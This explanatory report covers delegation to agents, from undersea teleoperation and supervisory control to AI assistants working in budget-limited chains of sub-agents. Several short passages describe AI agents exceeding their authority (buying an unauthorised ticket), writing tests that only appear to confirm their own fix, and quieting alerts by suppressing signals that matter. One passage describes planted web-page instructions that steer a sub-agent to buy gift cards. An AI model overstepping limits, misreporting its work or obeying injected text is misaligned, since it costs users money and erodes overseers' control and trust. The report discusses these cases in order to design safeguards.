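# Delegating to intelligent agents: supervision between full automation and teleoperation

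## What are delegation, full automation and teleoperation?

Delegation means giving an agent a task and some authority over how to do it, while keeping overall control and staying accountable for the result. People have long delegated to one another, and they now delegate to machines and programs. In teleoperation, a person controls a distant machine continuously and decides each of its movements. In full automation, a machine makes and carries out every decision without a person. Delegation falls between the two, because the machine decides some things, a person decides others, and the person can still step in.

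An agent is a machine or program that pursues a delegated task by choosing at least some of its own actions. It need not have a body. *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* counts both internet bots and unmanned aircraft as artificial agents because people deploy them to perform tasks on their behalf. Coding agents are typical. In an example from *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), a user asks one to "fix a piece of code". The request leaves nearly everything open, so the agent has to interpret it, plan the work, choose its actions and decide how to report back. The supervisor is the person who delegates, monitors and may intervene. In this example, the supervisor is the user, who reads the report and can halt the run.

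*Delegating to software agents* (Lewis and Milewski, 1997) distinguishes delegation from using a tool. Users of a tool perform the task themselves with the computer's help, whereas users who delegate entrust the task to an autonomous system and then monitor and evaluate its performance. Lewis and Milewski also defined delegation as passing on responsibility for a task, with authority to act, "without giving up control, or ultimate accountability". Stout, Dennis and Wells (2014), in *The Buck Stops There*, adopted that definition and built an experiment around a scenario in which a student gives a program her travel dates and preferences for a job interview, and the program finds a trip, books it and records the expense.

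The word "teleoperation" comes from engineering. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, described it in a 1987 chapter on robotics in space as extending a person's ability to sense and manipulate to a remote place. In an early example from nuclear laboratories, an operator stood outside a sealed "hot cell" and moved a pair of handles. Mechanical arms inside the cell copied the movements on radioactive material, and the operator made all the decisions.

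A spot-welding robot on an assembly line is fully automated in the sense that nobody chooses each weld as the robot makes it, though somebody decided where the welds should go, perhaps months earlier. "Full" therefore always refers to a particular period of operation, and it is useful to ask when that period begins and ends. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and benchmarks, states that fully autonomous AI agents are not yet in operation. That may well be right for agents with open-ended tasks, but full automation has long been common for small enough tasks, such as keeping a room at 20 degrees.

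Supervisory control is an engineering term for an arrangement between full automation and teleoperation in which a person intermittently sets goals or plans, a machine carries them out, and the person monitors and intervenes. Sheridan modelled it on a human supervisor directing a human subordinate. The supervisor sends goals, constraints, plans and contingencies to the machine. The machine reports what it has accomplished and where it has run into difficulty, and sends raw sensor data on request. The drivers of NASA's Mars Exploration Rovers worked roughly like this, writing each day's program on Earth for the rover to run. Sheridan adds that the subordinate need not be remote, so the idea also applies to a program on one's own computer. Supervisory control describes this loop of commands and reports, and delegation adds the questions of what the person has authorised and who is accountable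 for the result.

### A seabed inspection and a client meeting

Suppose an energy company wants to check a few kilometres of seabed pipeline for damage. It sends down an unmanned vehicle, tethered to a ship and fitted with cameras, lights and a small arm. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviews such vehicles, particularly how control varies with the degree of automation.

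Under teleoperation, a pilot on the ship controls the vehicle with a joystick for the whole dive, and the inspection stops if he leaves the controls. He decides where to go, how close to hover and whether a dark patch on the pipe is a dent or a shadow. The vehicle provides thrust, light and pictures.

Under full automation, the vehicle leaves its dock on a schedule, picks its own route, works around currents and lost fishing nets, decides which marks count as damage and reports its findings. The company has handed over judgement as well as steering to the vehicle. Nobody watches the dive, and people make any decisions afterwards.

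Under supervision, the person on the ship tells the vehicle which stretch of pipe to inspect, the minimum distance to keep from it, what to photograph, and to stop and call if its cameras pick up escaping gas. The vehicle then chooses its route, steers itself and reports its progress. The person still decides whether a dent is serious and whether to touch the pipe with the arm, and can take back the joystick.

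The other example is a software assistant with no hardware of its own. An architect asks it to move Thursday's client meeting to the following week and rebook the travel. The assistant can use her calendar, her email and her account with a travel agency.

Software has a close counterpart to teleoperation, which interface researchers call direct manipulation. The architect dictates every operation, telling the assistant to open the calendar, offer the client Tuesday at ten, send a message she has worded herself and buy a specific ticket. This saves her only some typing. Under full automation, the assistant detects the clash in her calendar before she does. It picks a date, writes to the client, cancels the old tickets at whatever fee applies and buys new ones, and she finds out when she next looks at her calendar.

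Under supervision, she states the goal and some limits: any day but Monday, no more than 400 euros, no explanation to the client of why the date moved. The assistant compares diaries and fares and proposes a date, a draft message and an itinerary, and she approves the message and the purchase. The assistant does the searching and comparing, while she keeps control of every step that commits her to something. How much she should keep is a matter of judgement. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, discuss a similar assistant and point out that it might reasonably move a routine appointment without asking, but perhaps not cancel an important meeting. However, an assistant that asks her to confirm everything isn't much help.

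### Capability, autonomy, authority and accountability

Discussions of "autonomous" systems tend to conflate four things: what the agent can do (capability), what it decides alone (autonomy), what its supervisor permits it to do (authority), and who answers for the outcome (accountability).

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that designers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. The seabed vehicle might be able to finish the dive unaided but still wait for approval from the ship at every marker. According to *Defining AI Agents*, most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which show what an agent can do but very little about how often it will do it without asking.

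In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) of ExxonMobil compare an AI agent's authority to that of an employee who can do a job alone but must still get approval first. They argue that an agent's capability limits what an organisation can sensibly permit, and that the organisation then decides how far below that limit to stay, given what could go wrong and whether anyone could reverse it. A weaker system may get more freedom than a stronger one if the supervisor keeps its task narrow enough.

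Zheng and colleagues combine permission and independence into a single "allowed autonomy level". It seems better to keep them apart when thinking about delegation, because an agent can act less independently than its permission allows, or more. The architect's assistant may have authority to spend 400 euros and still ask before spending 90, which is a nuisance. It may also buy a 600-euro ticket without asking, which it had no authority to do. Mittal and colleagues cite a study by Pochampally and colleagues in which people regretted delegating when an agent overstepped its authorisation, even though they rated the final result a success. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) builds the same distinction into its definitions. It measures how far an agent falls short only within the authority granted, and classes any behaviour outside it as a violation.

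Supervisors can state some of these limits precisely. In an example from *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), Alice lets her agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times, after which the permission expires. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) lists other restrictions, such as permissions that apply only in one region or only with several people's approval. It also says that limiting an agent's whole range of actions is hard, but limiting the resources it can reach is easier. The architect can therefore enforce her 400-euro cap with a payment limit, but no setting enforces "don't irritate the client".

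Unlike the other three, accountability doesn't transfer, on the usual view. The essay *Barings, Boeing, and Bots* says that "managers delegate execution, not accountability". When Alice's permission to trade runs out, she is still the agent's owner, and the owner is the accountable party. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which deals with agents that use a person's online accounts, makes the related point that the agent represents the account holder and never replaces her as the party to the contract.

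*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) instead includes accountability among the things that delegation transfers, along with authority and responsibility. It considers networks in which AI agents also delegate to one another, where it makes sense to ask each agent to account for its part. Much of the disagreement goes away once we specify to whom each party is accountable. The assistant can owe the architect an account of which ticket it bought and why, while the architect still owes the client an explanation if nobody turns up on Tuesday.

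It is less clear whether people feel that accountability stays with them. Stout and colleagues put their travel-booking case to 94 graduate business students and varied how accountable each would be for the result. The more accountable students were more willing to delegate, although the researchers had expected them to keep the task for themselves. The researchers suggest that these students may have seen the program as something to blame. This is weak evidence, since it comes from one experiment about stated intentions in an imagined scenario, but it suggests that people don't automatically feel accountable for what they delegate and that somebody has to hold them to it.

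### Why the range is more than a single line

Numbered scales of automation place every system on a line from teleoperation to full automation. The terminology for unmanned systems that the US standards institute NIST issued in 2008 lists "semi-autonomous" operation separately from the fully autonomous and teleoperated modes, but this middle category is too broad.

The pipeline inspection could be automated in at least two ways. In one, the pilot steers by hand while software examines every frame, decides what counts as damage and files the findings unreviewed. In the other, the vehicle steers itself and a person looks at every frame. Neither seems clearly more automated, because the company has handed over the judgement in the first and the movement in the second. A single number for the level of automation would not show which task had been handed over, and someone responsible for the pipeline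 needs to know that.

One remedy is to ask about each part of the work separately. Mirsky and colleagues observe that decision authority can vary across gathering information, analysing it, making a decision and carrying it out. A person may fix the goal and leave the method open, as the architect does when she names the week and the budget but not the airline. Feng and colleagues describe five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Within a single errand, the architect is close to an observer while the assistant searches for fares and an approver when it is time to pay.

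Approving only the last step is common, and one kind of software, the recommendation agent, is built for it. It prepares a few options and completes none of them until the user picks one. The students in the travel experiment were more willing to delegate to a program of this kind than to one that booked without checking with them. But approving the last step may give the user less control than it seems to, because earlier steps can limit the choices that remain. If the assistant has already asked the client about Tuesday, and the client has cleared the morning, the architect can still say no, but doing so would now inconvenience the client, which it wouldn't have done an hour earlier.

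Other differences don't fit on the line either. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) separates whether a person must approve an action from whether anyone can undo it. The system's design determines whether approval is required, while reversibility depends on the action. A calendar entry is easy to move back and a non-refundable ticket isn't, whether or not the architect approved it. Tomašev and colleagues also distinguish delegations by how finely the supervisor specifies the task, and by whether monitoring is continuous, periodic or triggered by particular events. A supervisor who watches the whole dive will notice very different things from one whom the vehicle calls only about gas, even if both have delegated the same decisions.

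The rest of this report covers what a person must hand over besides the task, and what the agent must take on for the handover to succeed. It also covers why engineers built full automation and teleoperation first, and what they have since developed between the two, both in proposed designs and in vehicles now operating. Later sections discuss how much detail an instruction needs, when an agent should stop and ask, and how far it may go beyond what it was told. All of this assumes a supervisor who notices when something is going wrong, and how well people do that is a question for experiments.

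## Why does delegating take more than assigning a task?

Assigning a task tells the agent what you want done, but not what it may spend, whom it may contact, what it should do if the plan fails or who will check the result. This is why Lewis and Milewski's definition also covers authority and accountability. They considered the benefits of delegating and also its drawbacks, which are easy to forget if you think of delegation only as a way to save work.

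The architect could probably move her client meeting herself in fifteen minutes. To delegate it, she has to work out and explain what she wants, wait for the assistant to finish, and read what it did. She also gives up some control over messages sent in her name. If the assistant books the wrong week, she has to apologise to the client and move the meeting herself anyway. For one meeting, delegating may well not be worth the effort. Tomašev and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about AI agents that delegate to one another. Negotiating, agreeing terms and verifying the work all add overhead, so short, predictable tasks with little at stake may not justify these steps.

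Lewis and Milewski also argued that delegation needs trust and two-way communication. One-way instructions aren't enough because each side knows something the other doesn't. The architect knows that the client goes on holiday on Wednesday, for example, while the assistant knows that the airline has dropped its Tuesday flight. Trust matters because a supervisor who redoes all the work saves no effort by delegating it. Tomašev and colleagues define trust as how strongly the delegator believes that the agent can do the task within the stated limits and as she intended. They want that belief to match the agent's real abilities, so too much trust is as much a fault as too little.

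Lewis and Milewski describe controls that a supervisor can use before, during and after the work. Beforehand, the architect can set a budget and ask to see the plan. While the assistant works, she can ask for progress reports or cancel the task. Afterwards, she can compare the new booking with what she asked for. One kind of control can partly make up for another. But if she inspects a non-refundable ticket after the purchase, she can only learn about the assistant, so most of her control over such purchases has to come before they are made.

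### What each side has to bring

Christopher Miller, in *Delegation Architectures* (2005), worked out what delegation requires for the operators of unmanned military vehicles, who may be searching a building or avoiding fire while also controlling several machines. He pointed out that people have been getting results from other autonomous agents for millennia, except that those agents were other people. From that experience he drew six requirements:

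1. The supervisor keeps overall responsibility for the outcome, and enough authority to match it.
2. The supervisor can give detailed instructions or loose guidelines, as she prefers, within the limits of what the subordinate can handle.
3. The subordinate knows the field and can work in it.
4. The supervisor knows what the subordinate can and cannot do. Where she has doubts, she gives more explicit instructions and watches more closely.
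5. The two share a language for talking about tasks, goals and constraints, and it is easy to use under pressure.
6. The act of delegating defines a "window of control authority" within which the subordinate may act.

Only the third requirement is about the agent's own competence. A more capable agent can take on more of the work, but the supervisor may still misjudge it or have no good way to instruct it. If the seabed vehicle accepts only coordinates, its supervisor cannot tell it to stay off the pipe without working out every coordinate that would bring it too close, however well it navigates. Miller distinguishes five ways of instructing, from naming a goal to setting general priorities, and a shared language must allow for them.

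Even within its window of authority, the subordinate may have to check in before it takes certain actions or uses certain resources. Miller expects a wider window to save the supervisor more work, so she has a continuing reason to widen it. He argued for his six requirements by analogy with human supervision, and neither of the two systems he then described was complete. It is therefore better to use the requirements as a checklist than to treat them as findings.

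### What the agent takes on

Miller's list mostly describes the supervisor's side. Falcone and Castelfranchi modelled both sides in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (1999). They write a task as a pair, τ = (α, g), where α is an action and g is the state of the world it should bring about. Someone who delegates an action also delegates some result of it, and someone who delegates a result also delegates at least one action that produces it, even if she doesn't know which. The distinction is useful because an agent can perform the action without achieving the result. If the architect's assistant emails the client and the email bounces, the assistant has performed the action, but the client still doesn't know the new date.

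In weak delegation, A builds B's behaviour into her own plan without asking B for anything. Suppose the client's office software reminds everyone about meetings a day ahead, so the architect sends no reminder herself. Falcone and Castelfranchi would say that she wants people to have a reminder, believes the software can send one and will do so in time, and prefers to get the reminder that way. These attitudes make up her trust in the software, or the "potential for relying on" it. Her decision to rely on it adds the goals that the software send the reminder and that she not send one herself. If B is an agent with intentions, A must also believe that B intends to do the task.

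Nobody has promised the architect anything, so she has no grounds for complaint if the client's office switches the reminders off. Under Lewis and Milewski's definition, this would be reliance rather than delegation, because she passes on no authority.

Strict delegation rests on an explicit agreement in which A asks B to do a task and B accepts. B believes that it can do the task, knows that A wants it done, intends to do it and has a commitment to A. A believes that B will do the task in time and has the goal of leaving it to B. Falcone and Castelfranchi require these to be mutual beliefs, which roughly means that each side holds them and believes the other does too. This prevents ordinary mistakes. If the assistant starts rebooking the architect's travel and she doesn't realise that it has accepted the task, she may buy a second ticket herself.

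The vocabulary of beliefs and commitments fits software a little awkwardly, but one can still ask for the practical equivalents: a message that accepts or refuses the task, a record of what the agent understood it to be, and a notice if it can no longer finish. Falcone and Castelfranchi also looked only at agents that want to help, setting aside those with goals of their own. Tomašev and colleagues instead start from what economists call the principal-agent problem, in which someone acting for another person has different motives and may withhold information. They think most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but warn that an agent can still pursue a badly stated objective in ways its designers never wanted. They expect the problem to grow once agents deal with other agents that serve different people.

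### Why something always stays open

In Falcone and Castelfranchi's model, closed delegation specifies the task completely, so the delegator expects the delegate only to carry out one or more elementary actions. Open delegation leaves part of the task unspecified. The delegator may name a complex action without giving the steps, or name only a result. Most real requests fall between these extremes.

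A can also leave open whether and when to act. "If the airline cancels the 8:15 flight, rebook me" states the condition in full, while "Rebook me if it looks as though there'll be trouble" lets the assistant decide what counts as trouble. Even the first instruction may involve some discretion, because finding out whether the airline has cancelled the flight can take planning.

Whenever A names an action but leaves the method open, she also delegates to B the work of finding a plan, applying it and sometimes choosing between alternatives. An architect who says "get me to Lyon by Tuesday noon" delegates a search and several decisions as well as the trip itself.

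Falcone and Castelfranchi go further and claim that delegating to an autonomous agent always requires some openness, because the agent has to monitor and adapt its actions while it carries them out. For example, the seabed vehicle's supervisor can specify the route to the metre, but the vehicle must still correct for the current. The "always" is partly a matter of definition, though. A script that replays the same twelve mouse clicks doesn't adapt, but Falcone and Castelfranchi would presumably say that it isn't an autonomous agent.

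Their practical argument is more persuasive. People often delegate because the agent has up-to-date local knowledge, expertise, reaction speed or a physical skill that they lack. The supervisor on the ship can't specify how to get round a fishing net that nobody knows about yet. In such cases, people delegate so that the agent can choose the method.

Falcone and Castelfranchi acknowledge a drawback of open delegation: the more an agent can solve problems for itself, the more likely it is to do something the supervisor didn't expect. Sometimes it will do more than she asked, or something different that serves her better, and they classify several levels of such help. Open delegation can also divide knowledge of the plan between the supervisor, A, and the agent, B. If A delegates only part of a plan, B may not know the rest, and if A leaves the method open, she may not know how B does its part.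 They can then complete a plan that neither knows in full, although at least one of them knows each part.

So it is important to decide who checks the result. A can check it herself, leave the checking to B, give it to a third agent or do without. She may choose without noticing, because roles and habits often determine who checks before anyone discusses it. For example, if the architect never opens the itinerary, she has either left the checking to the assistant or done without it.

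An agent's check on its own work is weaker evidence than it seems. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, gives the example of a coding agent that repairs a security flaw and then writes tests, which the repair passes. The tests are evidence about the behaviour they exercise, but they may not show that the flaw is gone, because the same process produced both the repair and the tests.

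### Checking, undoing and questioning

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind extended these ideas to AI agents. They say that several properties of a task should shape how it is delegated, and the two that matter most here are verifiability and reversibility. Verifiability is how hard and expensive it is to check the outcome. A mathematical proof in a form that a computer can check is easy to verify, but open-ended research is not. Reversibility is how far the task's effects can be undone.

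A supervisor needs to consider both how easily a result can be checked and how easily it can be undone. The architect can verify a train ticket at a glance, but if the ticket is non-refundable, checking it after purchase won't undo a mistake. A draft design brief is hard to judge but easy to withdraw. Tomašev and colleagues would let a system automatically reassign reversible work that has failed. If the work is critical and irreversible, they want the system to stop or call in a person.

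They also propose a rule they call "contract-first decomposition". A delegator should hand over a task only if there is a precise way to verify the outcome. If there isn't, it should keep splitting the task until each piece can be verified with the available checks. A large programming job might become functions, each with its own tests. The rule works less well when good parts don't guarantee a good whole. An assistant could check every address and date in the architect's proposal to a client without knowing whether the proposal is persuasive. Tomašev and colleagues accept that people will disagree about subjective work even with detailed criteria, and they add procedures for settling disputes.

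In management theory, the "zone of indifference" is the range of instructions that a subordinate will carry out without stopping to think about them. The idea can also be applied to AI. On this view, a current model's safety training and standing instructions set the range, and the model complies with anything that doesn't clearly violate them. A wide zone may do little harm in a single agent, but in a chain of agents, small misunderstandings can pass from one to the next without any of them objecting. Suppose a user wants to reach London by ten without spending too much. Her assistant asks another agent for the cheapest arrival before ten, and that agent books a train at 4:50 in the morning with two changes. She would have paid £15 more to sleep until six, but neither agent objected because each instruction was harmless.

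Tomašev and colleagues want agents to recognise when a request is safe but ambiguous, and then to challenge it or ask a person. They call this "dynamic cognitive friction". The aim is reasonable, but they don't show how to build an agent that objects to the 4:50 train without also objecting to every other request. Their paper proposes a framework, reports no experiments, and describes its suggested additions to existing software protocols as "merely illustrative". Its advice on verifying and reversing tasks seems sound on the argument alone, but nobody yet knows how well the complete system would work.

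### A chain with a £300 limit

Suppose the user in Leeds lets her assistant spend up to £300 on trains, taxis and a hotel until Friday. The assistant delegates the train booking to a travel sub-agent, which may spend up to £200 on rail only, until noon on Thursday.

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) lists the conditions for such a step. The sub-agent's permissions and scope must lie within the assistant's, its budget must not exceed what the assistant has left, and its permission must not outlast the assistant's. The example meets these conditions because rail is among the permitted purchases, £200 is less than £300, and Thursday comes before Friday. But if the assistant has already paid £130 for a hotel, it has only £170 of its £300 left and cannot grant £200.

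The sub-agent may be able to do more than its permission covers. Suppose that its usual role is to book trains, coaches and flights. Under the rule in *Bounded Agents* (2026), its scope is whatever its role and the assistant's scope have in common:

{trains, coaches, flights} ∩ {trains, taxis, hotels} = {trains}

In this design the surrounding infrastructure calculates the overlap, and the agent cannot influence the result. This matters because the sub-agent reads web pages, which might contain instructions to buy gift cards. *Overlaying Governance* argues that instructions in a prompt cannot reliably prevent such attacks once an agent has access to powerful tools. A limit outside the agent still holds when someone has misled it, so the attacker might waste £200 on train tickets but couldn't spend the hotel money.

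Checking each step separately isn't enough once the assistant has several sub-agents. It could give £200 to one for trains and £150 to another for the hotel. Each amount is below £300, but together they come to £350. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) avoids this by reserving each share at the moment the assistant grants it, so that the shares and whatever the assistant keeps can never exceed what it had:

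£200 for trains + £100 for everything else = £300

The system must also make each reservation in one indivisible step. Otherwise, it might check two simultaneous requests against the full £300. If the train then costs £140 and the sub-agent returns its unused £60, the assistant has £160 left for the hotel and taxis.

A ceiling can also fail over several purchases. Suppose the sub-agent buys a ticket for £120, finds that it has the wrong day and buys another for £120. A system that only compares each purchase with the £200 ceiling will approve both, although they total £240. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) identifies this gap in an existing scheme, which attaches a spending ceiling to each permission token and leaves the running total to other software. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, closes the gap by subtracting every purchase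 by a sub-agent from the parent's budget as well.

Now suppose the only sensible train arrives after the underground has closed. The sub-agent has money left for a taxi but no authority to buy one. The assistant has that authority, so it can book the taxi itself. If the railway cancels every train and the user would have to fly, neither agent may buy the ticket, since she never permitted flights. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* requires a new grant of authority in such cases, because the assistant cannot delegate authority it doesn't have.

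In *Overlaying Governance*, an agent may use a resource only if a chain of delegation leads back to a human user who may use it herself. If the user loses access to the company's travel account, the assistant and the sub-agent lose it too. The framework also lets her limit how far authority can be passed down the chain. With a depth limit of one, the assistant could delegate to the travel sub-agent, but the sub-agent could not delegate further.

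Somebody still has to decide whether "rail" includes a seat reservation, the station car park or a replacement bus. *Overlaying Governance* leaves these decisions to whoever writes the rules for each field. Notice that a permission has been cancelled may also take time to reach an agent that has lost its connection, so *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* recommends short-lived permissions for risky actions.

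The evidence for these designs is mostly mathematical. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* proves that delegation cannot create extra budget if every step follows its rule. *Overlaying Governance* proves results about who gets access and measures how much its checks slow a system down. These results are useful only where software enforces the rules, and Tomašev and colleagues note that MCP, a widely used protocol for connecting AI models to tools, has no built-in way to restrict a caller to part of what a tool can do. Narrowing an agent's permissions also doesn't improve the choices it makes within them, as with the 4:50 train, which was by rail and well under £200.

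### Who answers for the chain?

Authority shrinks along the chain, from £300 to £200 to the price of a ticket, but the user remains accountable for the full £300. If her employer is paying, she has to explain every purchase, including those made by a sub-agent she may never have heard of. Mateescu's *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes delegation in organisations as redistributing responsibility without removing it.

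Tomašev and colleagues propose that checking and liability should pass through each link in a chain of agents. If A delegates to B and B to C, then B checks C's work and sends A a signed confirmation. A checks B's work and whether B checked C's work properly. If a mistake by C costs A money, A claims against B, even though C was at fault, and B claims against C.

This is familiar from the building trade, where B and C are firms with bank accounts, but a program has only the money that somebody gives it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents post a deposit before they start work, but a person or company would have to fund the deposit. For the rail ticket, the claims would have to end with the user, the firm that provides the assistant or the firm that runs the sub-agent.

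In a long chain, it may be unclear who is liable. Tomašev and colleagues warn of an "accountability vacuum" when many agents separate a user's request from the final action, because no user could reasonably audit them all. They suggest "liability firebreaks", which are points in the chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down, in effect insuring the user, or stop and ask the user for fresh authority. For the trip to London, the firm behind the assistant might promise to refund any wrong ticket. If it won't, the assistant would have to ask the user before bringing in the sub-agent.

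Keeping people accountable can also go wrong when a person has no meaningful control and is there mainly to absorb the blame. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "moral crumple zone", a term they take from Elish. A user who must answer for a sub-agent that she couldn't see, refuse or stop would be in this position. Miller's requirement that authority should match responsibility rules this out. So do Mateescu's conditions for legitimate delegation, which include permission that the user can withdraw, clear limits, oversight that she can follow and a real chance to contest what the agent does. One failure Mateescu describes is authority that comes from a default setting the user never meaningfully chose.

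*AESP* requires the human to sign a certificate and a policy before each sub-agent can be created. The sub-agent's requests for review also go to her, since the parent agent cannot approve them. She knows what is acting in her name, but the protocol allows chains up to five levels deep, so she could have a lot to sign. Tomašev and colleagues worry that people who receive too many requests will approve them out of habit. The two proposals are in tension, and neither includes a test of how many requests a person can consider properly.

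Companies have managed long chains of human delegation for centuries without anything like this apparatus. Dykstra gives four reasons why software should be different. A colleague who approves a change is responsible for it by default and can be questioned or punished, but nobody is responsible for a change an agent approves unless someone has arranged it. Meetings and audits run at the pace of human work, so agents can overwhelm them. Outsiders can steer an agent by planting text in what it reads, which is easier than deceiving an employee. And people usually show when they are unsure, while AI systems sound much the same whether or not they have good grounds for what they say.

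Some of these reasons may not last. Researchers can measure how well an AI system's expressed confidence matches its reliability, and developers may improve the match. Faster review tools might help with the pace. But improving a model won't make it liable for a ticket, because liability depends on laws and contracts.

### Would a clearer specification be enough?

For a simple purchase like this, trust and discussion largely make up for sloppy instructions. The user could have written: "Buy one standard-class single on the 7:15 from Leeds to London on Tuesday, pay no more than £70, and stop if it has sold out." That leaves almost nothing to interpret, so closed delegation to a simple program would do, and a more elaborate arrangement would waste effort.

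However, the user had to study the timetable before she could write that sentence, and by then she had done most of the work. Falcone and Castelfranchi's point about local knowledge applies here. When she delegates because she doesn't know which trains are running, a complete specification would have to contain the information she wants the agent to find. The supervisor of the seabed vehicle has a harder task, because some of what she would need to specify depends on currents that change during the dive.

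Longer instructions don't remove the need for interpretation. Dykstra observes that the goals and policies people give to agents "are not complete specifications", and describes a security agent told to reduce the volume of alerts, which it could do by suppressing noisy signals that matter. Its supervisor can add an instruction forbidding that, and perhaps more later, but an attacker can keep looking for whatever the instructions don't cover.

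A better version of the objection is that the supervisor could specify a test for success and leave the steps to the agent. This is close to contract-first decomposition, and it suits programming tasks with good tests. But the agent may pass the test using a method the supervisor would have refused. Someone also has to write a test that captures what the supervisor wants, and for the architect's proposal that may be harder than writing the proposal.

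Even a perfect specification would only describe the task. The agent that buys the 7:15 ticket still needs access to somebody's money, somebody should check that it bought only one ticket, and somebody has to be responsible if it bought two. Precision is more useful for setting limits on the agent than for listing its actions. The user can't foresee which trains will run, but she can set the £200 limit, the restriction to rail and the Thursday deadline in advance, and software can enforce all three even if the timetable changes.

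## Why were early systems built as either teleoperated or autonomous?

Engineers developed teleoperation and full automation to solve different problems. People who handled radioactive material needed to use human judgement inside a sealed room without entering it, while factory managers wanted machines to make the same weld in the same place all day. Engineers could solve either problem without solving the other, which is probably the main reason these two extremes came first.

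### Hands on the far side of a wall

In the early 1940s, Raymond Goertz began the work that led to Argonne National Laboratory's "master-slave" manipulators, the kind of arms used in hot cells. William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan of MIT described the machines in IEEE Spectrum (1967). The operator's "master" arm had joints much like a person's, except that its elbow telescoped instead of bending. The "slave" arm inside the cell passed any resistance back to the master, so the operator could feel when it touched something. The aim was for the operator's hands to feel and work as if at the remote site.

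At first, cables and metal tapes joined the two arms, so the operator had to stay close. According to Sheridan's *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, electrical and hydraulic links soon replaced them, and closed-circuit television then let the operator sit any distance away. The US Navy attached such arms to submarines, and offshore oil and cable-laying firms used them in place of divers.

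*Superman* (Brooks and Sheridan, 1979) opens with a well-known success. In 1966, a lost hydrogen bomb lay on a steep slope at the edge of an undersea canyon off Palomares, Spain, with its parachute drifting in the current. The crewed submersible Alvin got tangled while attaching a marker and had some trouble getting free. Alvin then kept its distance while an unmanned vehicle called CURV attached the lines and raised the bomb. Within a decade, the number of remote vehicles in use grew from a handful to more than 50.

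These designs were built for a skilled operator who gave the task her full attention and could see and feel the results almost immediately. Draper points out in *Human factors in telemanipulation* that this arrangement is unusual because the operator depends completely on displays, and the machine mimics her actions instead of acting on her decisions. The operator therefore supplies all the judgement. When performance was poor, the natural remedy was to improve the connection between operator and machine, such as with sharper pictures, stronger force feedback or a headset that turned the remote camera as she turned her head.

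### Machines meant to work alone

People had to program and repair factory robots, but the robots needed very little from them while running. By 1970, Unimation, General Electric and a few other manufacturers had begun using fairly simple assembly-line robots, mostly for spot welding and paint spraying. A factory could deliver each car body to the same place, so the robot hardly had to sense anything.

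Researchers in artificial intelligence wanted machines that could cope with less orderly surroundings. At MIT, Heinrich Ernst built a computer-controlled hand that felt around for blocks and then stacked them or put them in a box. Marvin Minsky's group there worked on giving a manipulator sight. From 1966 to 1972, researchers at the Stanford Research Institute developed Shakey, a wheeled robot with a camera. Given a goal such as pushing a block to a certain place, Shakey's programs planned a sequence of actions and carried it out. Shakey operated in rooms prepared with plain walls and large, simple objects. *Study and Development of Techniques for Automatic Control of Remote Manipulators* (1976) also aimed to design a system that could do simple remote tasks in a partly unknown environment without human assistance.

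In this tradition, the person states a goal at the start and looks at the result at the end. Any help in between is a sign that the machine isn't finished. According to the website Robotics Through Science Fiction, people in the 1960s kept a human in the loop when a capability was too hard to program, so teleoperation came to look like a degenerate form of autonomy.

Neither tradition had much use for a supervisor.

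### What delay does to the operator

Teleoperation works well when the operator can see the effect of a movement as she makes it, but over long distances she sees it late. Ferrell and Sheridan put the average delay between a command to the Moon and the first sight of its effect at 2.6 seconds. For Mars they gave a minimum of 188 seconds, but this is about the one-way travel time of light at the closest approach, so the operator would wait more than six minutes. Vehicles that communicate with their ship by sonar also have delays, because sound is much slower than radio. Brooks and Sheridan calculated that every 1,600 metres of depth adds about a second in each direction.

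Adams (1961), in *An Investigation of the Effects of the Time Lag*, studied people tracking a moving target through a delayed control. Ferrell's MIT doctoral thesis, *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (1964), examined the handling of objects, which usually stay still while the operator thinks. In an early experiment, Ferrell and Sheridan asked people to grasp a small block with a device that could move in two directions, with a delay of zero, 1.0, 2.1 or 3.2 seconds.

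Delay makes it easy to correct the same error twice. Suppose the gripper is four centimetres short of the block. The operator pushes forward four centimetres, sees no change and pushes again. When the delayed picture shows both moves, the gripper is four centimetres too far forward. Operators avoid this with the "move-and-wait" strategy, in which they make one move, wait a full delay to see where the gripper ended up, and then make the next. Each move is "open-loop", meaning the operator gets no feedback while making it.

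Move-and-wait is accurate and reliable, but slow. Ferrell and Sheridan stated in words that completion time is approximately linear in the delay, and that it depends directly on the number of open-loop moves, because each one costs a delay. In symbols, this is roughly

T ≈ T₀ + N × D

where T₀ is the time the task takes without delay, N is the number of moves and D is the delay before the operator sees the effect of a move.

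With ten moves and a delay of three seconds per move, the operator spends 10 × 3 = 30 seconds waiting, so a task that takes 20 seconds without delay takes about 50. With a delay of 376 seconds, twice the published figure for Mars, the same task would take more than an hour.

Delay affects delicate work most because such work needs more corrections. When three people later used a more flexible arm with a 3.5-second delay, the delay most affected the parts of the task that needed the most precision, such as the final positioning of an object.

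The strategy also works only if the operator can wait, which isn't possible when a cable is drifting or a patient is bleeding. *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, a study aimed at remote surgery, found that people began to move and pause at delays beyond about 1.5 seconds. When they had to keep to a set pace, their accuracy tended to get much worse beyond that delay, and some couldn't finish in the 90 seconds allowed. The threshold depends on the task, and in some alignment tasks people start waiting at a quarter of a second.

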